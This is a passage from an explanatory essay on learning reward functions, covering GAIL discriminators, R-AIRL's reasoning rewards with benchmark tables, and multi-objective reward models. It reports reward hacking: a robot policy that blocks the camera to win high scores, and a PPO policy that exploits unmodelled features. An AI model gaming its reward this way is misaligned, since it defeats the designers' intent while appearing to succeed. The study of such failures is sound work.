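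The tests used simulated robots, with rewards learned from camera images. In a task where an arm lifts a toy banana, ordinary GAIL's discriminator kept classifying its 50 training demonstrations correctly, but classified more and more held-out demonstrations as failures. The new discriminator classified both sets correctly throughout, and its policy came close to the expert. In a harder task, stacking one cube on another, the new method did much better than GAIL but fell short of the expert.

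The same loss also reduced reward hacking. When Xu and Denil trained a stacking policy on an ordinary reward model, the arm learned to block the camera's view of the cubes, because the model gave high scores to these unfamiliar images. They then trained a discriminator to recognise states like those in the labelled data, and set the reward to zero in all other states. With this change, the stacking policy reached the best possible performance.

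η, the assumed share of successes in the policy's behaviour, must be set in advance. A value of 0.5 worked best in the lifting task. When η was too low, the discriminator classified everything as a failure, and when it was too high, everything as a success. A fixed η also can't stay accurate, since the share of successes should rise as the policy improves. Even a correct η sets only how much of the policy's behaviour counts as good, and the network determines which part.

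Other prior knowledge can go wrong less predictably. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) learned rewards from fixed recordings and compared the unlabelled approach with the rule used in TRAIL, which forbids the discriminator to separate episodes by their opening frames. The rule is sensible, because the robot has not yet done anything good or bad in those frames, but it raised returns in one task and lowered them in another. In a block-sliding task, returns were 173 with neither method, 214 with the unlabelled approach and 224 with TRAIL's rule. In a task with a toy banana, they were 232, 257 and 178 respectively.

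### Putting the expert's style on both sides

Language models make the labelling problem worse because a critic can often recognise who wrote a text from its style alone. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that labelling all expert text good and all policy text bad, as GAD does, teaches style instead of reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, changes both sides:

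- The positives are the expert's solutions plus any of the policy's solutions that reach the same final answer.
- The negatives are the policy's other solutions plus expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus.

Both sides now contain expert-style and policy-style text, so recognising the author is no longer enough to determine the label. The critic scores individual tokens, and the policy's reward is AIRL's log D − log(1 − D), averaged over the solution. Fanconi and colleagues tried scoring only the last token, every 15th token and every token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K), mixed academic questions (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason), with margins of error of about 1.5 to 2.5 points. The last column gives the results of training with an exact checker.

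| | Fine-tuning on expert | Last token | Every 15th | Every token | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| **MMLU-Pro** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
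| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| **MedReason** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine settings when the best of its three versions is taken in each, and the version that scores only the last token also won seven on its own. The clear gains are all on GSM8K, and the others are within the margins of error. Scoring every token was risky. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K it gave 38.4%, far below fine-tuning, which Fanconi and colleagues attribute to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens adding noise to the reward.

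An ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model supports the argument about style. When the labels depended only on who wrote the solution, the policy answered 31% of GSM8K questions correctly. Labelling the policy's matching answers as positive raised this to 56%. Adding corrupted expert solutions barely changed accuracy but improved the reward. With all the corruptions, the reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.54, and its correlation with formatting was 0.11, compared with 0.28 when labels depended only on authorship.

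I would not read much into the claim that R-AIRL needs no checker, though.

Matching the expert's final answer is nearly the same test as a checker's, because the experts' answers on these benchmarks are normally correct. Training directly on the checker's result also did better in all nine settings. R-AIRL adds a reward that engineers can reuse. Using this reward to choose among 16 sampled solutions gave higher accuracy than choosing at random in 26 of 27 cases. When Fanconi and colleagues planted a single error in a correct GSM8K solution, the reward fell most sharply within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the critic had been trained on the same kinds of errors.

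The prior knowledge here is the rule that matching answers mean good reasoning. This rule counts a solution as good when two mistakes cancel out to give the right answer, and counts careful reasoning as bad when one slip at the end makes the answer wrong. It also can't be applied to open-ended questions, because good answers to them differ.

### Scoring several qualities separately

A last approach gives the reward model more detailed labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network with two outputs. The first uses the Bradley-Terry loss to learn from ordinary comparisons. The second uses a squared-error loss to learn to predict people's ratings of separate qualities, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Because both outputs use the same internal representation, the network has to represent verbosity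 and correctness separately, which should help the first output distinguish them.

They tested this with PPO and best-of-N selection on prompts unlike the reward model's training data. The tests used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a larger gold reward model as the judge. The joint model's gold score rose throughout and beat every alternative. Using the comparison output alone worked about as well as averaging both outputs, so the ratings seem to help mainly by shaping the shared representation. The ratings covered only answers already in the comparison data, so extra answers can't explain the gain.

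Two of the alternatives show how partial knowledge can fail. ODIN, which separates only length from quality, improved the gold score a little in best-of-N selection but lowered it under PPO, evidently because the policy could exploit features other than length. Zhang and colleagues also trained the comparison model and the rating model separately and averaged their scores. This helped under PPO but did worse than the plain comparison model in best-of-N selection, because the rating model was weak on its own.

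Their theory guarantees that an answer with a high comparison score also has at least a certain average rating, but only if ratings and comparisons broadly agree. Another problem is that a plain average counts verbosity in an answer's favour, just as it does correctness. Separate ratings make it possible to ignore length, but somebody still has to decide to ignore it.
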